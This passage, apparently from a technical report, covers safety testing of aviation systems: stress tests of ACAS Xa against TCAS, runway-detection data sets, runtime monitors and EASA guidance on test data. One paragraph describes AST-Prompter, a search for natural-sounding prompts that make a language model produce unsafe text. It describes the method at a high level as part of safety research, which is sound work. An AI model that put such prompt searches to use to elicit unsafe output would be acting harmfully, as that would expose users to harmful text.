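This *differential* version of the search gives a reward for an NMAC with the new system and an equal penalty for one with the old. If there is no NMAC, the score improves as the miss distance shrinks with the new system and grows with the old. The score also includes the sum of both paths' log-likelihoods, so likely encounters still score higher.

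The researchers searched 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in an NMAC with ACAS Xa, from ten starting encounters. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 NMACs with TCAS, from 22 starting encounters. Lee and colleagues found this reassuring because it agrees with the random simulations, in which ACAS Xa was also safer. The agreement is weak confirmation, because several paths from one starting encounter may be variations on the same failure, and the number of failures a search finds isn't an estimate of risk.

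ACAS Xa avoids some nuisance alerts by waiting longer, which can leave crews too little time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one case, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet a second, or 4,800 feet a minute. ACAS Xa told its crew to level off, but they couldn't do so in time. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both crews earlier, and the aircraft missed each other. In another case, the aircraft passed safely when TCAS gave no resolution advisory, but the response to ACAS Xa's advice brought them together.

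TCAS also had problems with late advice. In one encounter, the aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as they crossed. The pilots' responses brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots reacted. They then crossed a third time, which ended in an NMAC. ACAS Xa advised slightly earlier and kept to its advice.

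Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of encounter is. The figures below are invented:

| | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS | NMACs per 10,000 with the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encounters | 2 | 1.5 |
| Steep encounters | 10 | 20 |
| All, if 1% are steep | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| All, if 10% are steep | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The new system is safer if fewer than about 5% of encounters are steep, and more dangerous otherwise. Lee and colleagues judged that all the ACAS Xa failures they found in the differential search were operationally rare. Whether the failures matter depends on that judgement, which is based on knowledge of air traffic, not on the search.

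### Flights with real aircraft

In two major flight tests, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters. They used the data to update and validate their simulation tools, and pilots commented on the alerts. These flights couldn't measure the risk of an NMAC because the scripts kept the aircraft safely apart throughout.

ACAS Xa then went through a nine-month operational trial in ordinary, unscripted traffic across the United States. The trial showed that the traffic advisories needed changes and the software that tracks other aircraft needed adjusting. Both problems could be found without an NMAC. In September 2018, RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the next collision avoidance standard.

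Monitoring continues once the systems are in service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a record of the advisory. Regulators and researchers collect these records to look for problems.

### When pilots don't follow the advisory

In the searches, every simulated pilot followed advisories perfectly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The experiments on surprise suggest that real pilots may respond late, weakly or not at all.

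In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told one crew to descend while their TCAS was issuing instructions to climb, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed their own TCAS's instructions to descend. Katz and colleagues identify TCAS's fixed assumptions about pilot behavior as a factor in the collision.

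The searches on ACAS Xa could not have produced this accident, because the simulated pilots might fly the wrong way during the first five seconds but always complied after that. The designers treated the pilot's response delay as random when they calculated the cost table, so the table makes some allowance for slow pilots. To test how well that allowance works, the search would need a model in which pilots sometimes follow the controller instead.

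TCAS's estimated benefits give a rough idea of how much compliance matters. Suppose that in one encounter in ten, one of the two crews ignores its advisory and the aircraft behaves as if it had no system. The average risk ratio is then

0.9 × 1/62 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.027

The system now cuts the risk by a factor of 37 instead of 62. Even the lower figure may be optimistic, because a crew that flies against the advisory can do more harm than one that ignores it. Pilot procedures give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions once they know that a crew is responding to an advisory.

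### A limit that both systems share

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

The jet carried TCAS, which worked as designed. According to the NTSB's final report, the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was at a height of 448 feet and the helicopter was about one nautical mile away. The crew didn't mention the advisory aloud, and they pulled up abruptly only about a second before impact.

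*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) explains why no resolution advisory followed. TCAS withholds these advisories from descending aircraft below 900 feet and climbing aircraft below 1,100 feet to limit nuisance alerts. Pilots also learn not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

ACAS Xa has the same height limits. In simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS but no resolution advisory. Differential stress testing cannot detect this shared weakness, because when both systems have an NMAC in an encounter, the penalty cancels the reward.

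Investigators then lowered the limit to 300 feet in the simulated ACAS Xa, which reduced the risk of an NMAC by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, which is for rotorcraft, reduced the risk by more than 50% without any change to the jet's TCAS. These figures apply to the circumstances of this accident. The limit was meant to reduce nuisance alerts, and Wagner doesn't estimate how many more of them a lower limit would cause.

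A bill since introduced in the U.S. House would have the FAA require ACAS Xa on more aircraft, and ACAS Xr on rotorcraft in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. The bill also covers ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and which the jet lacked. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported on 18 November that the House and Senate had agreed on requirements for ADS-B In but were still negotiating the provisions on military aircraft.

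### Proofs about a neural network

The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its costs more compactly. The approximation can change the advice, especially where two advisories have nearly equal costs, so evidence about the table doesn't automatically apply to the network. These networks were one of the first applications of *neural network verification*, in which researchers try to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range.

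Many networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose a network with one such unit compares climbing with descending when another aircraft is h feet below. It calculates the cost of climbing minus the cost of descending as

D = max(0, 300 − h) − 200

We want to prove that D is negative, meaning that the network advises climbing, for every h from 150 to 1,000. If h is 300 or more, the unit outputs zero and D is −200. If h is between 150 and 300, D is 100 − h, which is never higher than −50. These two cases cover every height in the range, which no number of simulated encounters can do. If we extend the range down to 50 feet, the proof fails and gives us a counterexample. At 50 feet, D is +50, so the network advises descending towards the other aircraft.

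Each unit can be on or off, so the number of combinations doubles with every unit added. Twenty units have about a million, and 300 have about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools therefore have to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

Even a complete proof covers only the stated property. Katz and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. The proof assumes that the inputs are correct, and it doesn't show that the pilot will comply or that the aircraft will climb fast enough. To prove that no collision follows, researchers also need a model of how the aircraft and pilots behave. According to Lee and colleagues, such proofs often rely on simplified models or cover only part of a system because the full problem is too large.

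Choosing the property can also be difficult. The ACAS X table issues no advisory when no manoeuvre would help, so it violates the reasonable-sounding property "Always issue an advisory when a collision is imminent." A network that copied the table perfectly would therefore fail the proof, and someone would have to decide whether the property or the system is at fault.

### From aircraft to language models

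Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. Their search varied the wind and the points along the route to look for inconsistencies in the predicted path. It found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

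In an example from Koren and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the search controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. A pedestrian can always step in front of a car too late for it to stop. Without a reward for choosing likely events, the search could fill its results with collisions that no driver would have avoided.

Katz and colleagues also cite AST-Prompter, a 2025 system that applies the method to language models. It searches for prompts that lead a model to produce unsafe text, favouring those with low *perplexity*, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. This preference serves the same purpose as the encounter model for aircraft, because it steers the search away from gibberish that nobody would type. But predictable text isn't necessarily what users write. The aircraft encounter model came from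 nine months of recorded flights, and a comparable model for prompts would need records of what people ask.

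## Building a test set for runway detection

The testers of ACAS X could describe an encounter with a few numbers, so they could generate millions of encounters from recorded traffic. A camera-based landing system takes whole images as input. Its testers must either collect these in flight, which is slow and expensive, or render them on a computer and show that a rendered runway is about as hard to find as a real one.

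### From a photograph to a position

Airliners can already land themselves by following radio signals from equipment on the ground. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, point out that this equipment is expensive and that automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can handle, so crews use them only in bad weather. A camera needs nothing on the ground, and it still works if satellite navigation fails. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, describe a camera system for small aircraft built by Daedalean, a Swiss company. It works in four steps:

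1. A neural network searches the image for runways and draws a box around each one.
2. The software cuts out the chosen runway, and a second network locates its edges and its near end.
3. Ordinary geometry converts these lines into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway.
4. A filter combines successive estimates to smooth out errors.

The geometry relies on the fact that a runway looks smaller from farther away. If it is W metres wide and d metres away, its width in the image, in pixels, is

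w = f × W / d

where f depends on the camera. For an image 1,024 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, f is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide then takes up 143 pixels from 280 metres away, but only 6.7 pixels from 6 kilometres. If the network measures it one pixel too narrow at that distance, the aircraft appears to be 7.1 kilometres away. The system looks up W in a database, so an error there also shifts the result. On one of Daedalean's test flights, a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate both its distance and its height.

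If the system misses the runway, it gives no guidance. A pilot can still land by eye, but an aircraft without a pilot needs another source of guidance or has to climb away. A false detection is more dangerous, because the guidance may look normal while it leads the aircraft towards a taxiway or a closed runway. Even when the system puts a box around the right runway, a small error in the corners can cause a large error in the estimated height.

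### The first LARD data set

LARD stands for Landing Approach Runway Detection. Ducoffe and colleagues, most of them at Airbus and French research institutes, published it because they knew of no public set of runway images showing the view from the front of an aircraft.

They first defined the ODD. Its main part is an *approach cone*, the positions and orientations an aircraft could plausibly have on its way to the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a slope of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and at most 4 degrees to either side, which is about 390 metres at 3 nautical miles. Other limits cover how far the aircraft may pitch, roll or point away from the runway.

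They then placed a virtual camera at random positions in the cone and rendered the view with Google Earth Studio, which builds scenes from satellite photographs. Someone has to mark the four corners of each runway only once, by latitude and longitude. Software can then calculate where the corners fall in any image, so labelling thousands of images takes little more work than labelling one. For real images, the researchers took frames, with permission, from landing videos on the web and marked the corners by hand.

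| Part of LARD | Images | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, rendered | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, rendered | 2,212 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

The rendered test images show only airports that are absent from the training set, so they test whether a detector can find runways it has not seen before. The real images test whether a detector trained on rendered images works on photographs.

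A data set can include images outside the ODD even when the ODD is written down. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked 12,212 of the training images and found that only 64% were inside the approach cone.

### More runways and more renderers

The first LARD covered only situations with a single candidate runway, but airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the data set to about 110,000 rendered images from 260 of the world's busiest airports. The images come from three satellite map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Half the airports are for training and half for testing.

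An aircraft lining up with one of two parallel runways may also be inside the other's approach cone, or just outside it, so the software checks the aircraft's position against every visible runway. It labels a runway "In ODD" if every measurement is within the limits, and "Extended ODD" if any is outside them but still within twice the limits.

LARD 2.0 favours completeness over representativeness. For each runway and renderer, the researchers drew ten random positions in each of three distance bands, spread evenly between the limits of the cone. The cone now allows slopes from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, so about 70% of the positions should be steeper than 3.5 degrees or shallower than 2.5, whereas airliners normally descend at close to 3 degrees. A detector's score on the set is therefore not its expected score on real landings, even if the rendering is perfect.

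The researchers also dropped 40 of the 300 busiest airports because their satellite imagery was poor, and discarded many individual images for problems such as missing or badly degraded runway markings. These exclusions make sense when the rendering is at fault. But some real runways have worn markings, and excluding images of them may have made the test easier.

### What the detectors scored

To score a detector, testers compare its box with the correct one. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, which gives the *intersection over union* (IoU). Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square, but the detector's is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detector's box counts as a detection if the threshold is 0.5 and as an error if it is 0.75. *Average precision* is a single score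 that reflects both how many runways the detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct.

Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only In ODD runways and another to find both kinds. These are their average precisions at a threshold of 0.5:

| Detector trained on | Tested on In ODD runways | Tested on both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| In ODD runways | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| Both kinds | 87.0% | 96.7% |

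The first detector's boxes are often loose, and its score on In ODD runways falls to 81.2% at a threshold of 0.75. The later steps can correct some of this, because the second network looks for the runway's edges itself, but Bougacha and colleagues didn't test those steps.

The 87.0% understates the second detector's performance because the In ODD test counts runways it finds just outside the cone as false detections, even though its developers intended it to find them. The researchers propose an extended score that counts Extended ODD runways as correct targets whenever that improves the result. With this score, the two detectors perform almost the same (96.5% and 96.9%).

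This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it would be a poor measure of safety. It uses the detector's predictions to select the ground truth, and the Extended ODD runway may be the parallel one that the aircraft is not supposed to land on.

### The gap between rendered and real images

Bougacha and colleagues also trained 11 detectors on different combinations of the five renderers. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane's images and poorly on the other renderers' images. Bing Maps and ArcGIS both use flat satellite photographs, and a detector trained on either did reasonably well on the other's images. The detector trained on all five renderers had the best average score.

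These results suggest that detectors trained on simulated images may also fail on real photographs. If a detector can learn the look of one simulator so closely that it fails on another, it may also have learned features that all five renderers share and real cameras don't. Training on several renderers should reduce the problem, but measuring by how much requires real images, and Bougacha and colleagues report no scores on any. The 103 real images in the first LARD are too few for this. They show 38 runways, so even a detector with a perfect score on them could still fail on up to about 8% of runways.

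### What the ODD leaves out

Both versions of LARD exclude fog, rain, cloud and darkness, as well as partly hidden runways and runways without the standard stripes at the near end. Daedalean's ODD is a little wider, but it still requires visibility of at least 4 kilometres and the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon.

There is a case for starting with good weather, because a system that works only on clear days could still prevent many accidents. According to figures that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, more than 90% of accidents happen in conditions good enough to fly by sight, and 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. But the weather can change during an approach, so someone or something has to notice when the system is outside its ODD.

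Images of bad conditions are scarce. Few aircraft land in such conditions, because pilots of small aircraft avoid fog. Collecting images deliberately means paying for an aircraft and crew, and some of the situations are dangerous to fly. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of the aircraft into 1,000 cells and had images from about 700. Most of the empty cells were hazardous positions, such as a steep approach from far off to one side. Their set also needed more images of bad weather, desert backgrounds and very wide runways.

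Companies that have footage tend to keep it private. Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean has released neither its networks nor its training data. Amateur videos on the web don't record where the aircraft was.

Labelling also takes a lot of work. A trained person needs about 20 seconds per image, so Daedalean's 200,000 real images took roughly 1,100 hours. In one campaign, six hours of flying produced about 20,000 images, which would take more than 110 hours to label.

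### Synthetic weather and damaged images

Bougacha and colleagues plan to use flight simulators to render cloud and darkness on demand. An easier method is to damage existing images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to LARD's rendered test images, at three levels of severity. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box or scored an IoU below 0.7. The small detector they used made errors on 20.2% of undamaged images.

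| Corruption | Errors, mild | Errors, medium | Errors, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Excess brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

The first row is suspect because its synthetic fog, taken from a general-purpose set of corruptions for photographs, covers near and far objects alike. In real fog, contrast falls steeply with distance. If visibility is 2 kilometres, a runway 500 metres away keeps nearly half its contrast, while one 3 kilometres away keeps about 1% and is practically invisible. A detector that copes with the synthetic fog can tolerate a pale, patchy image, but it may still fail to find a runway in real fog.

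I know of no good evidence that success on synthetic weather carries over to real flights. Dario and colleagues left out LARD's real images because they had trained the detector only on rendered ones. Balduzzi and colleagues used 30,000 synthetic images in development but kept them separate when measuring performance, because they didn't think a score on them indicated real-world performance.

A detector's failures on synthetic images are more informative than its successes. If it fails when the renderer lowers the sun, its developers know to film real landings in low sun next. To find out whether successes carry over to real images, testers could film some landings in haze, render the same positions with the same haze, and check whether the detector fails at the same positions in both sets. They would learn more about the renderer from a few dozen such pairs than from another 100,000 rendered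 images.

### Ten thousand images from fifty landings

Real footage has a different weakness because consecutive images are nearly identical, so they aren't the independent trials that the rule of three assumes. Suppose testers film 50 landings, keep 200 images from each, and find no failures in the 10,000 images. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% if the images are independent, and 6% if all 200 from a landing always succeed or fail together.

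The truth lies between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a clustered sample is worth as

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where N is the total number of images, m is the number from each landing, and r is the correlation between the results of two images from the same landing.

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound on failure rate |
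|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 3,344 | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Even a correlation of r = 0.1 removes 95% of the apparent evidence. The testers can't estimate r from a test without failures, because they can't tell whether failures come singly or in runs. They would need to get r from another source.

The figure of 6% is also preferable because the filter bridges isolated misses. Only lasting failures endanger a landing, and for these the images from one landing do succeed or fail together. If the 50 landings used only five runways, the testers would have even less evidence about performance on a sixth runway.

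Dependence can also spoil the split between training and test data. If testers divide the images at random, the test set will contain near copies of training images. Dario and colleagues therefore kept all images of each runway together when they set some aside to check their detector during development.

### Daedalean's studies with EASA and the FAA

Daedalean first worked with the European regulator, EASA, on how to approve neural networks in aircraft. One study, which ended in March 2020, used landing guidance as its example, and a second used the detection of other aircraft. The main result of the studies was a development process that adds checks on the data, the training and the trained network to the usual engineering steps. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reported that the findings contributed to guidance EASA proposed in April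 2021 for AI that assists people.

The studies also examined *generalisation*, which is how well a network performs on data it hasn't seen. Mathematicians can derive guarantees from a network's complexity and training, but these are still very weak. Balduzzi and colleagues mention an image classifier that was right 65% of the time, though the theory guaranteed only a little over 5%. They recommend relying on large test sets instead.

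The study with the FAA included test flights in Florida on 31 March 2021. A Cessna 182 with a camera under its wing made 18 approaches at two airports, not counting the landing at the end of each flight.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief losses in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on 2 |
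| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all, despite glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance from a shorter distance as the light faded |

On the two approaches without guidance, the system first detected a parallel runway and failed to converge on the correct one. It detected that its estimates were too uncertain to use. Between airports, it briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. It found no runway on the last landing, in low light well outside its ODD. The FAA pilots noted that in the evening they could see a runway that the system didn't detect.

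Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights show that it can guide an aircraft to an unseen runway, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. It succeeded on five of seven approaches to two unseen runways, both at the same airport. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

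The team also calculated an illustrative formal guarantee of generalisation, which limits how far the network's average error on all runways could be from its average error on a test set. They had not collected a held-out test set, so they took the errors on images used to check the network during development and assumed that a million test images had given the same result. The limit was about 0.03, with errors measured in multiples of the uncertainty that the network predicts.

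This calculation treats the million images as independent. At six images a second and 90 seconds per approach, they would come from about 1,850 approaches. If each approach counted as a single trial, the limit would widen from 0.03 to about 0.67. The team also left out one runway where the network's errors were clearly biased, probably because it had too little training data. Leaving it out made the method easier to illustrate, but a test of generalisation should include runways on which the network does badly.

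The FAA released the report in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). EASA used Daedalean's landing system as a worked example in its guidance. Regulators have since moved on to harder cases. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) concerns level A, the strictest level of development assurance, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that conventional assurance is compatible with machine learning only up to level C, and only for a few applications.

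### Monitors that reject images

If the test set covers only clear days, the aircraft needs a way to tell when the detector is out of its depth. A *runtime monitor* is software that runs alongside the detector and rejects images or results it considers unreliable. Dario and colleagues tried three kinds on LARD's 2,212 rendered test images:

- The *ODD monitor* uses other sensors, such as satellite navigation, to check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone.
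- The *out-of-distribution monitor* measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejects values that were rare in training.
- The *out-of-model-scope monitor* looks inside the detector and rejects a result if the network's internal values differ from those that accompanied correct detections in training.

Together, the monitors caught about half the detector's errors. They also rejected many images on which the detector was right.

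| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

The detector was wrong on 20.2% of all the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column. The first two monitors were hardly better than that, and only the one that looks inside the detector was clearly better. Together, the three monitors caught half the errors, but this is much less impressive than it sounds because they rejected two fifths of all the images. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

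The ODD monitor enforces the limits within which the developers have evidence. It isn't meant to predict errors, and a detector may still work beyond those limits. The detector tested was small, and the researchers deliberately chose simple monitors. They concluded that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

The out-of-distribution monitor did very well on the damaged images in some cases and badly in others. It caught every error caused by severe noise and nearly every error in severe fog. But with mild noise, it rejected 99.8% of images, and the detector was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected 19.4% of images, almost the same share as for undamaged images, and missed about 85% of the errors. That blur evidently changes the four measurements very little, even though it nearly doubles the detector's error rate.

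A monitor can therefore miss whatever its designers didn't think to measure, so it has to be tested on conditions that weren't used to design it. The effect of false alarms also depends on whether they cluster. Scattered rejections do little harm, but if a monitor rejects every image in a harmless haze, the aircraft loses guidance for the whole approach and the pilot has to take over at short notice.

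Daedalean's prototype had an out-of-distribution monitor too, but it was unfinished and switched off during the Florida flights. The system withheld guidance at Vero Beach because its uncertainty estimates were high. Another option is to check whether the measurements agree with one another. Bougacha and colleagues cite work by Valentin and colleagues that borrows such a check from satellite navigation. Four corners provide more information than is needed to calculate a position, so one badly placed corner will conflict with the rest.

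The *safety net* described by Christensen and colleagues gives a much stronger guarantee. They took simplified versions of the ACAS X table and of the neural networks that compress it, compared each network with its table at every entry, and stored the correct advice wherever the two differed. The aircraft's computer checks the stored advice first and uses the network only if it finds no match. The combination therefore gives the correct advice for every entry in the table, although an aircraft in flight will usually be between entries.

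This works because the inputs are a few numbers and the right answers already exist, neither of which is true of a camera. The number of possible grey images of 128 by 128 pixels, the size of Daedalean's runway cut-outs, has more than 39,000 digits, and no table gives the correct runway for each image. A safety net could check software that turns the aircraft's estimated position into steering commands, but not whether the camera system had found the runway.

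## What aviation regulators ask of test data

In a concept paper on machine learning, EASA explains what a company seeking approval for a system such as Daedalean's landing guidance should show about its test data. The company should define the system's operational design domain (ODD), show that the data are representative and complete, keep them separate from the training data, and check performance throughout the ODD. EASA doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried to meet parts of this guidance for collision avoidance. They found large gaps in their data and a serious problem with one of the recommended statistics.

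### From guidance to binding rules

The concept paper isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare until formal rules exist. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works with a person who oversees it (Level 2). EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge.

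The rules themselves are less advanced. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This first proposal is a general framework, and EASA needs a second one to write it into the regulations for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second would follow in 2026. When EASA (2026) described its work to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, it listed the first proposal and the proposed Issue 03 but no second proposal.

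Engineers also need an agreed way of complying, which industry standards usually provide. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are writing the one for machine learning in aircraft through a joint committee formed in 2019. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee seems to have missed that target, because EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, lists ED-324 as still under development. A supporting document is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

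### What the applicant has to show

EASA divides the work into numbered objectives. These matter most for testing:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | List the parameters of the ODD and the range of each |
| DA-04 | Set requirements for the data, including their origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence |
| DM-07 | Check the data against those requirements |
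| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data |
| LM-12 and LM-13 | Test the model under small disturbances and in adverse conditions |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD was right and that the test data covered all of it |
| LM-16 | Confirm that testing of the trained model is complete, including coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters |

For the runway detector, the list under DA-03 might include the aircraft's distance from the runway, the height of the sun and the visibility. The range allowed for one item can depend on another, as when the aircraft's permitted height depends on its distance from the runway. Under DA-04, the developers might require labels accurate to two pixels and a share of rainy landings that matches real use. EASA wants applicants to set their requirements before choosing a statistical method for DM-07, so that they don't pick whichever method gives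 the answer they want.

In safety-related applications, the test set should share no data points with the training data. This is a weak requirement for video, because near-identical images from one landing count as separate data points. EASA also warns that developers may need a new test set if they correct a model after a poor test result. The air traffic control agent Hawk probably needed new exercises for its second exam for the same reason.

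The test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do. For LM-13, the applicant adds corner cases inside the ODD, such as snow or fog, as well as inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to fool the model. An applicant who wants to use an approved system at another airport has to repeat the work for most of the data and testing objectives.

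EASA wants each data set to be both representative and complete. Adding enough rare cases to make a set complete overrepresents them relative to actual use, so the applicant has to keep them in a separate set or reweight the results.

### How many images a guarantee needs

Objective LM-04 asks for a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse a model could do in service than it did in development. EASA gives a classic formula for it:

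G < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

G is the gap between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The term d measures how complex a pattern models of this type can fit. For networks with a d of one million, limiting the gap to one percentage point with a δ of 5% takes about 125 billion training examples.

Like Balduzzi and colleagues, EASA therefore suggests relying on a large test set. The error bound then doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's true error rate exceeds its test error by less than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is now the number of test images. About 15,000 images are enough to keep this gap below one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the images must be independent and drawn from the conditions of use, so the guarantee depends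 on how strong the evidence is that the test set is representative.

### Whether the data match their target

DLR's researchers tried to provide such evidence for two neural networks that imitate simplified versions of ACAS X. VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them to turn. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), they examined 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, each recording one moment of an encounter.

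To judge whether data are representative, a tester has to compare them with the distribution expected in use. The researchers recommend taking that distribution from real flights or, failing that, from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert knowledge, in that order. For this demonstration they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, for example that differences in height follow a bell curve.

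They first tried the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA names. It divides a parameter's range into bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

A large χ² means that the data differ from the target by more than chance would explain, but for the same difference, χ² grows with the amount of data. If the other aircraft should be above in 50% of rows and is above in 50.2%, χ² is 0.016 for 1,000 rows, far below the 3.84 at which the test rejects the match. For 1.97 million rows with the same trivial difference, χ² is about 32, so the test rejects the match. In the study, the test rejected the match for all eight parameters, even one that matched its target almost perfectly. The test also assumes that the rows are independent, although many come from the same encounter.

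The researchers turned to measures of how large a mismatch is. For a target P and data Q, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is

Σ P × ln(P/Q)

which is zero for a perfect match. If the target puts 40% of encounters within 500 feet of height difference and the data have 90% there, the divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or 0.75. The researchers counted 0.5 or more as a fail. This is their own threshold, as EASA sets none.

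| Parameter | Bins containing data | KL divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: difference in height | 90% | 1.04 | Fail |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 | Fail |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | Excellent |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.024 | Excellent |
| HCAS: bearing | 99% | 1.12 | Fail |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | Fail |
| HCAS: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.044 | Excellent |
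| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | Excellent |

Half the parameters failed, but a parameter can fail because the target distribution is wrong. Most of the data on height difference lay within 500 feet, while the assumed bell curve extended to 2,800 feet. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters concentrate at small height differences, so the simulations may have been closer to real traffic than the target was. A false pass is more dangerous, and it happens when an applicant guesses a target that resembles the data but neither resembles real flights. Recorded traffic, which the developers of ACAS X used for their encounter models, would give a much better target.

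Their second measure, Cramér's V, was more lenient, and only relative heading failed it. They define it as √(χ²/n), where n is the number of rows, but the published values don't seem to fit this formula. For VCAS's time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, which with 1.97 million rows gives a χ² of about 3. The researchers report that the chi-squared test rejected this parameter, but it could not have done so with a χ² that low, since even perfectly matched data would average about 99 with 100 bins. The software may have divided χ² by the number of bins minus one as well as by n, which would make V about ten times too small. If so, all four parameters that failed on KL divergence should also have failed on V.

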